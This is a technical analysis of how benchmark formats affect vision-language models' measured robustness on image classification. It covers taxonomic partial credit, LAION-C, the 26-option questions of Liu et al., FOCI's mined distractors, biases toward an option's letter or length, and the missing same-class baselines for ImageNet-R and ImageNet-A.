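A model that can't name the species in an image may still know something about it. GPT-4V's accuracy on species rose to 53.1% when Kim and Ji had it list the visible features first, while LLaVA-1.5's stayed at 1.6%. But LLaVA-1.5 did better when it got a written description of the features instead of the image. It had learned something about which names go with which features but couldn't use this when looking at the image. An image benchmark should still count this as a failure, though the model failed because it couldn't connect the image to the name, not because it lacked the vocabulary.

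*The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) also states the taxonomic level in the question, then offers four options from that level. This makes clear how specific the answer should be, but it lets the model guess among four names.

### Partial credit from a taxonomy

A follow-up question requires another run of the model. An evaluator can instead keep the first answer and score how close it is to the label in a taxonomy. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson et al., 2025) does this with hierarchical precision and recall. Ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from one that is true but too general, or a near miss from a distant one. If the label is Norway spruce, for example, "pine tree" is closer than "cypress", but string matching rejects both.

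The evaluator first maps the reply to an entry in the taxonomy, which again takes some form of answer matching. Let A(x) be the set containing an entry x and all its ancestors. With p for the predicted entry and y for the label, the usual definitions are

hierarchical precision = |A(p) ∩ A(y)| / |A(p)|

hierarchical recall = |A(p) ∩ A(y)| / |A(y)|

Precision is the share of entries on the answer's path that are also on the label's path. Recall is the share of entries on the label's path that are also on the answer's path. In a simplified taxonomy, the path to the label "Norway spruce" is tree, conifer, pine family, spruce, Norway spruce, and the path to the answer "pine" is tree, conifer, pine family, pine. The paths share three entries, so the answer's precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5. The last column of the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, often called F1.

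| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway spruce | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| conifer | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| tree | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| pine | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| cypress | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Precision is 1 for every true answer, however general, and lower for every answer that names the wrong kind of tree. But when precision and recall are combined into F1, "pine", which is false, scores higher than "conifer", which is true, so a model judged on F1 can gain by guessing. It is better to report precision and recall separately. On a shift set, a fall in recall with steady precision would mean that the model's answers had become vaguer, while a fall in precision would mean that it was naming the wrong things.

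The scores also depend on how the taxonomy is built. If it had "organism" and "plant" above "tree", the recall of "tree" would rise from 0.20 to 0.43 and the precision of "cypress" from 0.50 to 0.67, for the same answers to the same picture. Scores from differently built taxonomies therefore aren't comparable.

Angheben and colleagues use a large language model, Llama 3 72B, instead of a taxonomy. Given the answer and the label, it puts the answer into one of six categories. Correctness is the share of answers that aren't wrong. Each of those answers also gets a specificity score: 0.25 for declining to answer, 0.5 for a generic answer ("dog" for a Samoyed), 0.75 for a close parent category ("warbler" for a golden-winged warbler) and 1 for the exact name or something more specific. A model's overall score is the harmonic mean of correctness and average specificity.

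The harmonic mean of correctness and specificity can be the same for models with different abilities. A model that answers "dog" for every dog has a correctness of 1 and a specificity of 0.5. A model that gives the exact breed half the time and a wrong breed otherwise has a correctness of 0.5 and a specificity of 1. Both have a harmonic mean of 0.67, although only the second can tell any breeds apart. As with hierarchical precision and recall, the two separate numbers are more informative.

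Taxonomic distance may help predict robustness as well as grade answers. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) measures how far a model's predictions on ordinary ImageNet images are from the correct labels in a hierarchy such as WordNet. Mistaking a Keeshond for a Samoyed is a smaller error by this measure than mistaking it for a sofa. The distance correlates strongly with results on several shifted test sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Some vision-language models with modest ImageNet accuracy hold up well on new datasets, perhaps partly because their mistakes are milder. However, this is a correlation across models, and the distance is measured on the original images, so it doesn't replace a test on the shifted ones.

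### Sixteen broad categories

If the labels are general, "dog" is the right answer. In Ging and colleagues' results, the best first-reply accuracy on ImageNet was 24 points below EVA-CLIP's. On COCO, which has 80 everyday categories such as "dog" and "boat", the best model was only 3 points below EVA-CLIP.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) is a robustness benchmark that groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 coarse categories: ball, bird, boat, bottle, butterfly, car and truck, cat, chair, dog, fish, fruit, instrument, primate, snake, timekeeping and tool. Each category has 273 images from ImageNet's validation set. The team removed images that also showed an object from another category, so that only one category fits each image.

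Broad categories make the task easy enough that a large vision transformer gets 99.8% on the undistorted images. To make it harder, Li and colleagues apply six artificial distortions at five strengths each, which gives 131,040 test images. They replace parts of the picture with small tiles from other images, shift strips of it sideways, redraw it as short vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes or stickers, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. They chose these because blur and noise, the usual distortions, are already common in the web images that current models learn from.

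The prompt for multimodal models is a full-list question with only 16 names. It includes examples for each category and instructions to guess if unsure and answer with exactly one word. The examples put lions under "cat" and couches under "chair", which might not be clear from the names alone.

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and completed 11,400 trials in all. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, answered questions about 48,000 of the distorted images. The table gives accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score about 6%.

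| Distortion | Best classifier (EVA) | Best human | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 67.5 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 47.0 |
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 55.3 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 34.3 |
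| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 29.1 |

GPT-4o scored above the human average overall. It did much better than the average person on checkerboards but worse on mosaics and glitched images, so a different mix of distortions could have reversed the order. Each person appears to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the "best human" score of 55.2% averages the best results of different people.

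These scores are little help in measuring the robustness gap of the two multimodal models, because Li and colleagues give no score for either on the undistorted images. With only 16 broad categories, their accuracy on those images was probably close to 100%, but that is a guess. For the vision transformer, both scores are available. It averages 57.3% on the distorted images, 42.5 points below its score on the undistorted ones. The benchmark's main results table lists that average beside a different baseline, the model's 88.6% accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Using that baseline would give a gap of 31 points, but it would compare accuracy on fine labels with accuracy on broad ones.

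Even a classifier needs a rule for turning its class probabilities into a broad category. Li and colleagues average the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category and pick the category with the highest average. This stops a category from winning just because it contains many classes, but it can put large categories at a disadvantage. Suppose one category has 100 dog classes and another has 10 cat classes. A classifier that puts 60% of its probability on dogs and 10% on cats averages 0.6% per dog class and 1% per cat class, so its answer becomes "cat". This evidently does little harm on clear images, given the 99.8%. It could lower accuracy somewhat on distorted images, where the classifier is less certain, while a multimodal model that answers in one word doesn't have this problem.

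### The same replies at different levels

A robustness gap can change with how specific the labels are, even when every reply stays the same. In this invented example, a model gives these answers to an open-ended question about 100 photographs of dogs and 100 sketches of the same breeds.

| Reply | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| the right breed | 80 | 40 |
| another breed | 15 | 25 |
| "dog" | 3 | 27 |
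| something other than a dog | 2 | 8 |

If only the right breed counts, accuracy falls 40 points, from 80% to 40%. If any dog counts, it falls 6 points, from 98% to 92%. If every true answer counts but a wrong breed does not, it falls 16 points, from 83% to 67%.

The 27 vague answers to the sketches need a follow-up question. If the model can name the right breed in two-thirds of the cases where it answered "dog", breed accuracy becomes 82% on the photographs and 58% on the sketches, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. In that case, 16 of the 40 points came from the model's choice of words. If it can't name any of them, the gap stays at 40 points because the model couldn't identify the breed from those sketches.

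A gap of 6 points and a gap of 40 can thus both be correct for one model. The 6-point gap is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether a camera will still notice a dog, and the 40-point gap for someone who wants to identify breeds. Comparing the model with a classifier's published gap on ImageNet-Sketch requires breed-level scores, because that benchmark keeps all the dog breeds. The level of detail should matter less on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which omit many of the fine distinctions, though a model can still answer "bird" where the label names a particular kind.

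## Twenty-six random options: ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet in Liu et al.

Liu and colleagues tried two other formats before settling on lettered options, which avoid the question of how specific an answer must be. When they asked openly for the main object, some models named something more common, such as "person" for a picture with the ImageNet label "bikini". They also tried listing every class name in the prompt, but this took more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and models built on the language model Vicuna can take fewer than 4,096. Models that could read the whole list often gave long replies and occasionally made up an answer.

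### The questions and the scores

Each question has 26 options, lettered A to Z. One is the correct class name, placed at random, and the other 25 are drawn at random from the dataset's other classes. The prompt includes an instruction to answer with only the letter. GPT-4o wrote ten equivalent wordings of the question for each dataset, and each image gets one of them at random. Contrastive classifiers choose among the same candidates, so random guessing is right about 4% of the time for both kinds of model.

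Liu and colleagues tested ten multimodal models with 4 to 10 billion parameters and six contrastive classifiers. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the 16 models.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet minus ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet minus ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 97.4 | 96.8 | 0.6 | 86.9 | 10.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 94.0 | 95.1 | −1.1 | 88.0 | 6.0 |
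| LLaVA-1.6 | 81.7 | 84.5 | −2.8 | 66.2 | 15.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 76.3 | 78.4 | −2.1 | 58.1 | 18.2 |
| SigLIP | 97.7 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 85.7 | 12.0 |
| CLIP | 96.3 | 95.5 | 0.8 | 81.8 | 14.5 |

The ImageNetV2 images come from the version whose selection rates are closest to ImageNet's. The classifiers of 2019 lost an average of 11.8 points on that version. In Liu et al., no model loses more than 1.2 points, and seven of the 16 do better on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. Sampling error for the strongest models is about 0.4 points either way, so SigLIP's gap could be zero, but LLaVA-1.5's improvement on ImageNetV2 is too large to be chance.

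Some of the improvement since 2019 may be real, since CLIP had already narrowed such gaps when it chose among all the class names. But the format must account for much of it. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) measured 83.0% on ImageNet for a SigLIP model of the same size choosing among all 1,000 names. With 26 names, SigLIP gets 97.7%. Differences between models shrink too, with SigLIP's lead over CLIP falling from 6 points to 1.4.

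### Why near misses disappear

Suppose a model ranks all 1,000 names for an image, and the right one comes in at rank r. Then r − 1 of the other 999 names outrank it. A question with k options adds k − 1 random distractors, and the model answers correctly only if all of them come from the 1000 − r names that rank below the right one. The probability of this is

P = C(1000 − r, k − 1) / C(999, k − 1)

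where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, give a more general version for software that recommends products, where evaluators often rank the item a user chose against a random sample instead of the whole catalogue. An item that a system ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 still has a better than 90% chance of reaching the top 20 when its competitors are 100 random items.

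For ImageNet the formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

| Rank of the right name | 4 options | 26 options | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| 6 | 98.5% | 88% | 0% |
| 11 | 97% | 78% | 0% |
| 51 | 86% | 27% | 0% |

The formula assumes that the model scores each option independently, so adding "sofa" to the list never changes whether "Keeshond" scores higher than "Samoyed". This is true of a contrastive classifier, which compares the image with one name at a time. The formula is an approximation for a multimodal language model, which reads all the options together and may rule some out or favour a particular letter.

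Suppose a shift makes a model miss an additional 11% of the images. With 26 options, the measured gap is 0.3 points if the right name drops from first to second place in all of those images, and 2.5 points if it drops to eleventh.

Many of the errors on ImageNetV2 seem to be near misses. The best classifier that Recht and colleagues tested in 2019 scored 83% on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNetV2. But the right class was among its five highest-scoring ones for 96% of the ImageNet images and 90% of the ImageNetV2 ones, a drop of only 6 points. A rough guess is that the right name ranks third when it is in the top five but not first, and eleventh when it is outside the top five. On that assumption, the classifier would score 98.5% on ImageNet and 96.9% on ImageNetV2 with 26 random options, so the same predictions would give a gap of 1.6 points instead of 11.

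A high score in this format is therefore weak evidence of accuracy with the full list. A model that ranked the correct name second for every picture would score 0% with all 1,000 names and 97.5% with 26, slightly above Qwen2-VL's score.

The format can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose model A ranks the right name first for 80% of the images and 51st for the rest, while model B ranks it first for 60% and second for the rest. A wins by 80% to 60% with the full list, but B wins by 99% to 85% with 26 random options. Hidasi and Czapp found that random sampling can change the ranking of recommender systems in the same way. Even when every model gets the same 26 candidates, the comparison measures how well the models rule out dissimilar classes, and a model that does this well may still be poor at telling similar classes apart.

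### More options and harder options

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL on ImageNet with different numbers of options. Its accuracy was 99.5% with four options, 99.1% with eight, 98.3% with 16 and 97.4% with 26. They describe the decline as slight, and it is only 2.1 percentage points, but the error rate is about five times as high with 26 options (2.6%) as with four (0.5%).

The number of distractors rises about eightfold, from three to 25. If all the errors were near misses, the error rate would grow by almost the same factor. Its slower growth suggests that Qwen2-VL gets some questions wrong with almost any set of distractors. For these images, the right name may rank very low, or the model may not have learned the word.

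Liu and colleagues also replaced the random distractors with the 25 class names most similar to the correct one, as measured by embeddings from the language model BERT. This lowered ImageNet scores by about 2 points each, to 95.1% for Qwen2-VL, 94.1% for CLIP and 96.2% for SigLIP. BERT compares only the names, so this method might pick "sea cucumber" as a distractor for "cucumber", though the two are easy to tell apart in a photograph. Geigle and colleagues pick distractors with a CLIP model, which also uses the image. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* later found considerably larger drops with the BERT method on newer models. Liu and colleagues tested this method only on ImageNet and a food dataset, so their results don't show whether harder distractors would bring back the ImageNetV2 gap.

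With random distractors, the strongest models score so close to 100% on ImageNet that the test can barely separate them, which is known as a ceiling effect. They score this high even though, by one estimate that Volkov and colleagues cite, about 20% of ImageNet's labels have some kind of problem. Only 32% of the pictures labelled "polecat", for example, have the correct label. But if a picture labelled "polecat" really shows a ferret, the 25 random distractors will rarely include a closer match, so the model picks "polecat" and is marked correct. Random distractors therefore hide errors in the labels as well as errors by the model.

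### Why ObjectNet still shows a gap

All 16 models score 6 to 22 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. This must be partly because ObjectNet's images are harder. In 2019, classifiers lost far more accuracy on the classes it shares with ImageNet than they did on ImageNetV2. When an odd angle makes an object unrecognisable, a model may rank dozens of wrong names above the right one, and 25 random distractors will then usually include at least one of them.

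The options are probably harder too, because the distractors come from ObjectNet's 313 classes. Replacing 999 with 312 in the formula gives a 92% chance of a correct answer at rank 2, compared with 97.5% on ImageNet, and about 43% at rank 11, compared with 78%.

These figures overstate the difference if a shorter list also has fewer confusable names. A name that ranks eleventh among 1,000 would rank about fourth among 313 if the list lost similar and dissimilar names at the same rate, and its chance would stay near 78%. The chance depends on the share of the other names that outrank the right one, which is probably higher on ObjectNet because its classes are all things that people could photograph at home. For a picture of a mug, 25 random ImageNet names usually include some dog breeds, which are easy to rule out, while 25 ObjectNet names are all household objects.

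The 10.5-point drop between Qwen2-VL's two scores isn't strictly a robustness gap either, because Liu and colleagues use all of ObjectNet, not just the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. The drop therefore combines the effects of different images, classes and distractor pools. To isolate the effect of the images, an evaluator would have to use only the shared classes and draw the distractors for both datasets from one list.

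Comparisons between models on ObjectNet don't have this problem, since every model gets the same images and candidates. LLaVA-OneVision scores 88.0% and SigLIP 85.7%, which supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that recent multimodal models have caught up with contrastive classifiers on ObjectNet, at least for telling an object from 25 random others.

### Different names for the same classes

Near misses explain why a gap shrinks, but not why LLaVA-1.5 does 2 points better on the shifted images when the distractors are equally hard. Different class names are one possible cause. Liu and colleagues study food images separately and list the food classes of both datasets in an appendix. The ImageNet list has "coho", "barracouta", "french loaf" and "ice lolly" where the ImageNetV2 list has "silver salmon", "snoek fish", "baguette" and "popsicle". If the questions used these names, the ImageNetV2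 questions were easier to understand.

Changing the class names alone can make a difference of this size. Volkov and colleagues tested SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP, with all 1,000 bare class names as prompts. Its ImageNet accuracy was 81.1% with the original WordNet names and 83.5% with the clearer names OpenAI introduced for CLIP.

The effect could be larger for a model with a weaker vocabulary, such as LLaVA-1.5. To test how much the language model matters, Liu and colleagues had a large multimodal model describe each ImageNet picture without naming the object. Two language models then chose among 26 names from the description alone. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, got 70.7% right, and the newer Qwen2 got 90.7%.

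Vicuna did especially badly on "sorrel", scoring 16%. LLaVA-1.5, which was given the pictures themselves, scored 20%, while a multimodal model built on Qwen2 scored 98%. A sorrel is a chestnut-coloured horse, and 25 random ImageNet names seldom include anything else that looks like a horse, so LLaVA-1.5 very likely didn't associate the word with horses. "Sorrel" is also a herb, and GPT-4 put it among the foods when it sorted the ImageNet names. The ImageNetV2 food list has no sorrel, probably because the name there made it clear that the class was a horse.

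LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, the two models with the largest reversals, are both built on Vicuna, which fits this explanation. But until someone runs both datasets with the same names, it remains a conjecture, and an ImageNetV2 gap of a point or two in either direction can't be attributed to the images.

### Errors that come from the letters

In a multiple-choice question, a model can also make errors unrelated to the picture or the names, such as those caused by a preference for a certain letter or position. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) measured this preference in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, using four-option questions about birds, dogs, aircraft, cars, food and wildlife. The options were descriptions of the classes, with or without the class name. Distractors came from unrelated classes in the easy questions and from the most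 similar classes in the hard ones. Each letter was the correct answer equally often. They also reversed the lettering, so that D came first and A last, to separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list.

On the hard bird questions without class names, LLaVA-1.5 13B chose "A" nearly three times as often as it should have, wherever A appeared in the list. InternVL2.5 8B chose A only slightly too often. On the easy questions, models chose the four letters about equally often.

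An even spread of letters doesn't guarantee correct answers, though. When the lettering was reversed, Qwen2.5-VL 3B's accuracy on easy dog questions fell from 100% to 73%, while Qwen2.5-VL 7B stayed at 100%. The 3B model may have picked the right description and then given the letter that normally belongs to that position.

If the correct letters are balanced, a model that always chose "A" when it had no evidence for any option would score no worse than one that guessed at random. A letter preference does harm when it outweighs the model's evidence for the right option. Atabuzzaman and colleagues estimated each model's preference from prompts without content and from a sample of real questions, then subtracted it from the model's letter scores. On dog questions of medium difficulty, with class names in the options, LLaVA-1.5 13B rose from 45% to 66%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B never gained as much as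 2 points, and it lost slightly in a few settings.

The questions in Liu et al. resemble the easy ones, since random distractors are mostly unrelated to the image. Letter preferences should therefore reduce strong models' accuracy on ImageNet only slightly. LLaVA-1.5 could lose more accuracy, particularly with 26 letters to choose from, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in that format.

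### Errors that come from the length of the options

The length of an option can matter even more than its letter. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) took the hard questions about 200 bird species and 120 dog breeds and had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions without changing their meaning. This gave four versions of each question: all options long, all options short, only the correct option short, and only the correct option long. They mainly studied diffusion models, which fill in a masked answer over several steps instead of writing it from left to right, but included ordinary multimodal models for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent on the bird questions without class names, where guessing would score 25%.

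| Model | All long | All short | Correct option shorter | Correct option longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.9 | 61.0 | 26.6 | 93.4 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 62.5 | 57.1 | 37.8 | 88.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 39.3 | 42.6 | 15.2 | 93.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 26.7 | 31.2 | 8.9 | 96.8 |
| LaViDa-Dream (diffusion) | 38.6 | 48.9 | 2.8 | 96.5 |

Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the same pictures varies by 67 points depending on the lengths of the options. LLaVA-1.5 7B barely beats guessing when the options are equally long but gets 96.8% when the correct one is longer, so it must be choosing mostly by length. Most models do about as well with four short options as with four long ones, so the loss of detail in shorter descriptions explains little of the effect. Including the class names raises Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy to 50.7% when the correct option is shorter.

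The effect almost disappears when the distractors are unrelated. On easy dog questions, four of the five diffusion models tested scored at least 97.5% whichever option was longer.

The options in Liu et al. are class names of a few words, so their lengths differ much less than those of the descriptions. The correct name and the distractors also come from the same list, so neither has a systematic advantage. The risk is greater if an evaluator explains only the correct name, for instance by writing "sorrel, a chestnut-coloured horse" among plain names.

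A model's preference for an option's letter or length affects its answers most when it is unsure what the image shows, which should happen more often on a shift set. Such preferences would then widen the accuracy gap by lowering accuracy more on the shift set than on the original, whereas random distractors narrow the gap. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would show how many answers depend on the letters. The effect of length is harder to check because the options must be reworded without changing their meaning.

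## Four options chosen by a contrastive model: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch in Geigle et al.

Geigle and colleagues give each question three wrong options similar to the right answer, so models often have to tell apart close classes such as Keeshond and Samoyed, which random options would seldom require. Oddly, all 12 models they tested score higher on ImageNet-R's paintings and toys than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Eight also score higher on ImageNet-A, even though its photographs were chosen to be hard.

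### How FOCI picks the wrong names

Their benchmark, FOCI (Fine-grained Object ClassIfication), builds and scores each question in four steps.

1. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an openly released contrastive classifier of the CLIP type, embeds the image and every class name in the dataset. It ranks the names by cosine similarity to the image.
2. The three highest-ranked wrong names become the distractors.
3. The model under test sees the image and the four names in random order, lettered A to D, with an instruction to answer with the letter.
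4. The reply counts as correct if it begins with the right letter.

Choosing distractors this way is called mining. Geigle and colleagues argue that it keeps the task about as hard as choosing from the full list, because even with thousands of classes most errors are confusions between similar ones. In a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, for instance, the cat breeds add little difficulty when the picture shows a dog.

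The questions are harder than those with random distractors. LLaVA 1.5 scores 62.4% on ImageNet here, compared with 76.3% in Liu et al., even though random guessing would score 25% here and only 4% there.

Many multimodal language models contain a CLIP image encoder, and choosing the answer options with a model's own encoder could have made the questions especially hard for that model. Geigle and colleagues therefore used OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, whose image encoder none of the 12 models uses.

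FOCI itself consists of nine datasets of aircraft, flowers, food, pets, cars, animals, plants and artefacts. Average accuracy on them ranges from 42.2% for Idefics-1 to 64.1% for Idefics-2. The shift sets are an additional test of the same 12 models, reported in an appendix.

### Higher scores on the shifted images

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
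|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics-2 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 93.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 71.2 | 71.0 | 90.6 | 67.2 |
| PaliGemma | 69.6 | 68.5 | 92.2 | 65.6 |
| InstructBLIP Flan-T5-XL | 66.2 | 69.7 | 90.6 | 64.5 |
| BLIP-2 Flan-T5-XL | 66.1 | 67.5 | 90.5 | 64.9 |
| InternLM XComposer 2 | 65.7 | 73.1 | 83.3 | 57.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 | 79.3 | 55.9 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 61.7 | 56.7 | 79.2 | 56.0 |
| MobileVLM V2 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 79.6 | 54.7 |
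| LLaVA-Next | 60.9 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 53.5 |
| Idefics-1 | 60.1 | 50.0 | 72.2 | 50.1 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna | 56.3 | 59.8 | 76.8 | 54.8 |

The models score 12 to 24 points higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. All 12 models lose accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, from 1.3 points for BLIP-2 to 10 points for Idefics-1.

Geigle and colleagues note that the changes resemble those of the CLIP models whose encoders the multimodal models use. They suggest that the encoder represents a sketch and a photograph of an object similarly enough for the language model to recognise both. This could explain a small gap, but not why paintings and plush toys should be so much easier than photographs, which they don't discuss.

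### Two hundred names instead of a thousand

FOCI takes its distractors from the class names of the dataset it is converting. ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch have 1,000 names each, while ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have 200 each. The appendix doesn't state whether its questions follow the same rule. If they do, far fewer similar names are available as distractors for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

The formula for random distractors shows how much the size of the pool could matter. Suppose a model ranks the right name second among 1,000 classes, and someone keeps that name and 199 others chosen at random. The name above it has an 80% chance of being dropped, which would put the right name first. If the right name ranks sixth, it has about a 33% chance of moving up to first.

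ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each use 200 classes deliberately chosen to be distinct, so near misses should disappear even more often than this. Even the best mining model can't find three hard distractors among 200 unrelated classes.

Contrastive classifiers provide a check because they choose from the class list without multiple-choice questions. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) describes the convention for ImageNet-A, which is to score only the 200 relevant classes and ignore a model's other 800 outputs. Testers commonly treat ImageNet-R the same way. *EVA-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 15 contrastive classifiers, presumably scored this way. The table gives results for four of them, in percent.

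| Contrastive classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.0 | 48.0 | 86.5 | 61.8 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 70.8 | 87.8 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, larger images | 76.6 | 77.5 | 89.0 | 61.0 |
| EVA-02-CLIP-L/14, larger images | 80.4 | 82.9 | 93.2 | 68.9 |

All 15 score 8 to 14 points higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, and at least 10 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch. The reversal on ImageNet-R therefore doesn't depend on multiple-choice questions or on answering in words. On ImageNet-A, only three of the 15 score higher than on ImageNet, by at most 2.5 points. The smaller pool may be enough to explain the reversal on ImageNet-R, but there seems to be a further reason for the results on ImageNet-A.

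### The missing control

Geigle and colleagues don't report accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, which the comparison needs. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured it for ImageNet-R's classes with 36 vision models, 16 of them contrastive classifiers. They restricted predictions to the 200 class names for both the photographs and the renditions. The ImageNet-R scores in the table are calculated from the relative drops they report.

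| Model | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Change from 1,000 classes | Change from same 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP SO400 | 80.8 | 96.3 | 91.4 | +10.6 | −4.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp data | 76.9 | 94.5 | 87.1 | +10.2 | −7.4 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 70.8 | 92.7 | 82.5 | +11.7 | −10.2 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 59.6 | 85.8 | 62.9 | +3.3 | −22.9 |
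| ResNet-50 | 80.0 | 93.8 | 40.8 | −39.2 | −53.0 |

All 16 contrastive classifiers are less accurate on ImageNet-R's renditions than on photographs of the same classes, by between 4 and 23 points. If the baseline is instead accuracy on photographs of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, all 16 wrongly appear to do better on renditions. That baseline also hides a difference between the two OpenAI models, the smaller of which loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger.

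PaliGemma is the only multimodal language model in both studies. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a single linear layer on its image features to predict ImageNet's classes, rather than asking it questions. Its accuracy with that layer falls from 95.8% on photographs of the 200 classes to 81.3% on ImageNet-R, whereas on FOCI's questions it rises by 23 points. The two results aren't directly comparable, since a layer trained only on photographs may do worse on renditions than the full model. Still, they are no reason to think that PaliGemma recognises renditions better than photographs.

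For the other multimodal models, only a rough estimate is possible. Restricting the list to 200 names removed between 61% and 81% of the contrastive classifiers' errors on photographs. If it removed the same share of LLaVA 1.5's errors, the model would score 85% to 93% on photographs of those classes. Its 79.3% on ImageNet-R would then be a drop of 6 to 14 points instead of a rise of 17.

On this estimate, seven of the 12 models lose accuracy on ImageNet-R across the whole range. For the other five, which include Idefics-2 and BLIP-2, accuracy could rise or fall. If the estimate is similar for ImageNet-A's 200 classes, all 12 models lose roughly 10 points or more on that dataset. The real drops may be smaller, because a shorter list can't fix every error a multimodal model makes, such as picking the right name but giving the wrong letter.

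Running the 12 models on existing ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, with distractors mined from the same 200 names, would settle the question.

### Options that are also true

Mined distractors can also lower the ImageNet scores by making label errors, such as the ferret labelled "polecat", more likely to affect the result. A CLIP model ranks names by how well they fit the picture, so a second true name is likely to be one of the three distractors it picks, whereas random selection would usually leave it out.

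Hendrycks and colleagues, in their ImageNet-A paper, give "eraser", "pencil sharpener" and "pencil case" as an example of classes that tend to overlap. If an ImageNet photograph labelled "pencil case" shows all three objects, the question may well include all three as options, and a model that picks "eraser" is marked wrong. ImageNet-A leaves out such groups of classes. The graduate students who built it also memorised the class list so that they could reject images containing more than one class.

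*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 8.5% of classifiers' errors on ImageNet to overlapping classes, compared with less than 0.8% on ImageNet-A. If overlap caused 8.5% of LLaVA 1.5's errors on ImageNet, those errors would lower its score by about 3 points. The share could be higher with mined options, since mining removes most of the unrelated names, but overlap is unlikely to explain a 17-point rise on ImageNet-R.

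*RRS-10K* (2026), a benchmark of rare scenes in satellite and aerial images, also ranks options with a CLIP-based model. It then discards the least similar names, which are too easy to rule out, and the most similar, which may be too hard to tell from the correct one. This makes a second correct answer less likely, but it also removes some of the similar wrong options that FOCI is meant to test models on.

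### A model that mines its own distractors

OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 could answer FOCI's questions too. Its score would be exactly the same as on the full list. Let s(c) be the similarity it computes between the image and class name c, let y be the right name, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the distractors. It answers correctly if

s(y) > max(s(d₁), s(d₂), s(d₃))

The distractors are the three wrong names with the highest similarity to the image, so they always include the highest-ranked wrong name in the dataset. OpenCLIP therefore picks the correct name from the four options only when it would also pick it from the full list. If it ranks "Samoyed" first for an image of a Keeshond, "Samoyed" is one of the options and OpenCLIP picks it again. Its accuracy would be the same with two options or ten, as long as the highest-ranked wrong name is included.

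Other contrastive classifiers can score higher on FOCI's questions than on the full list. Suppose the Keeshond is sitting on a sofa and OpenCLIP's three distractors are "Samoyed", "Pomeranian" and "chow". A classifier that ranks "studio couch" first and "Keeshond" second fails on the full list but gets this question right. The reverse can't happen, because a name that beats all 999 others also beats any three of them. Accuracy on FOCI's questions is therefore at least as high as on the full list, and the size of the gain depends on how often the classifier's highest-ranked wrong name is missing from OpenCLIP's three distractors.

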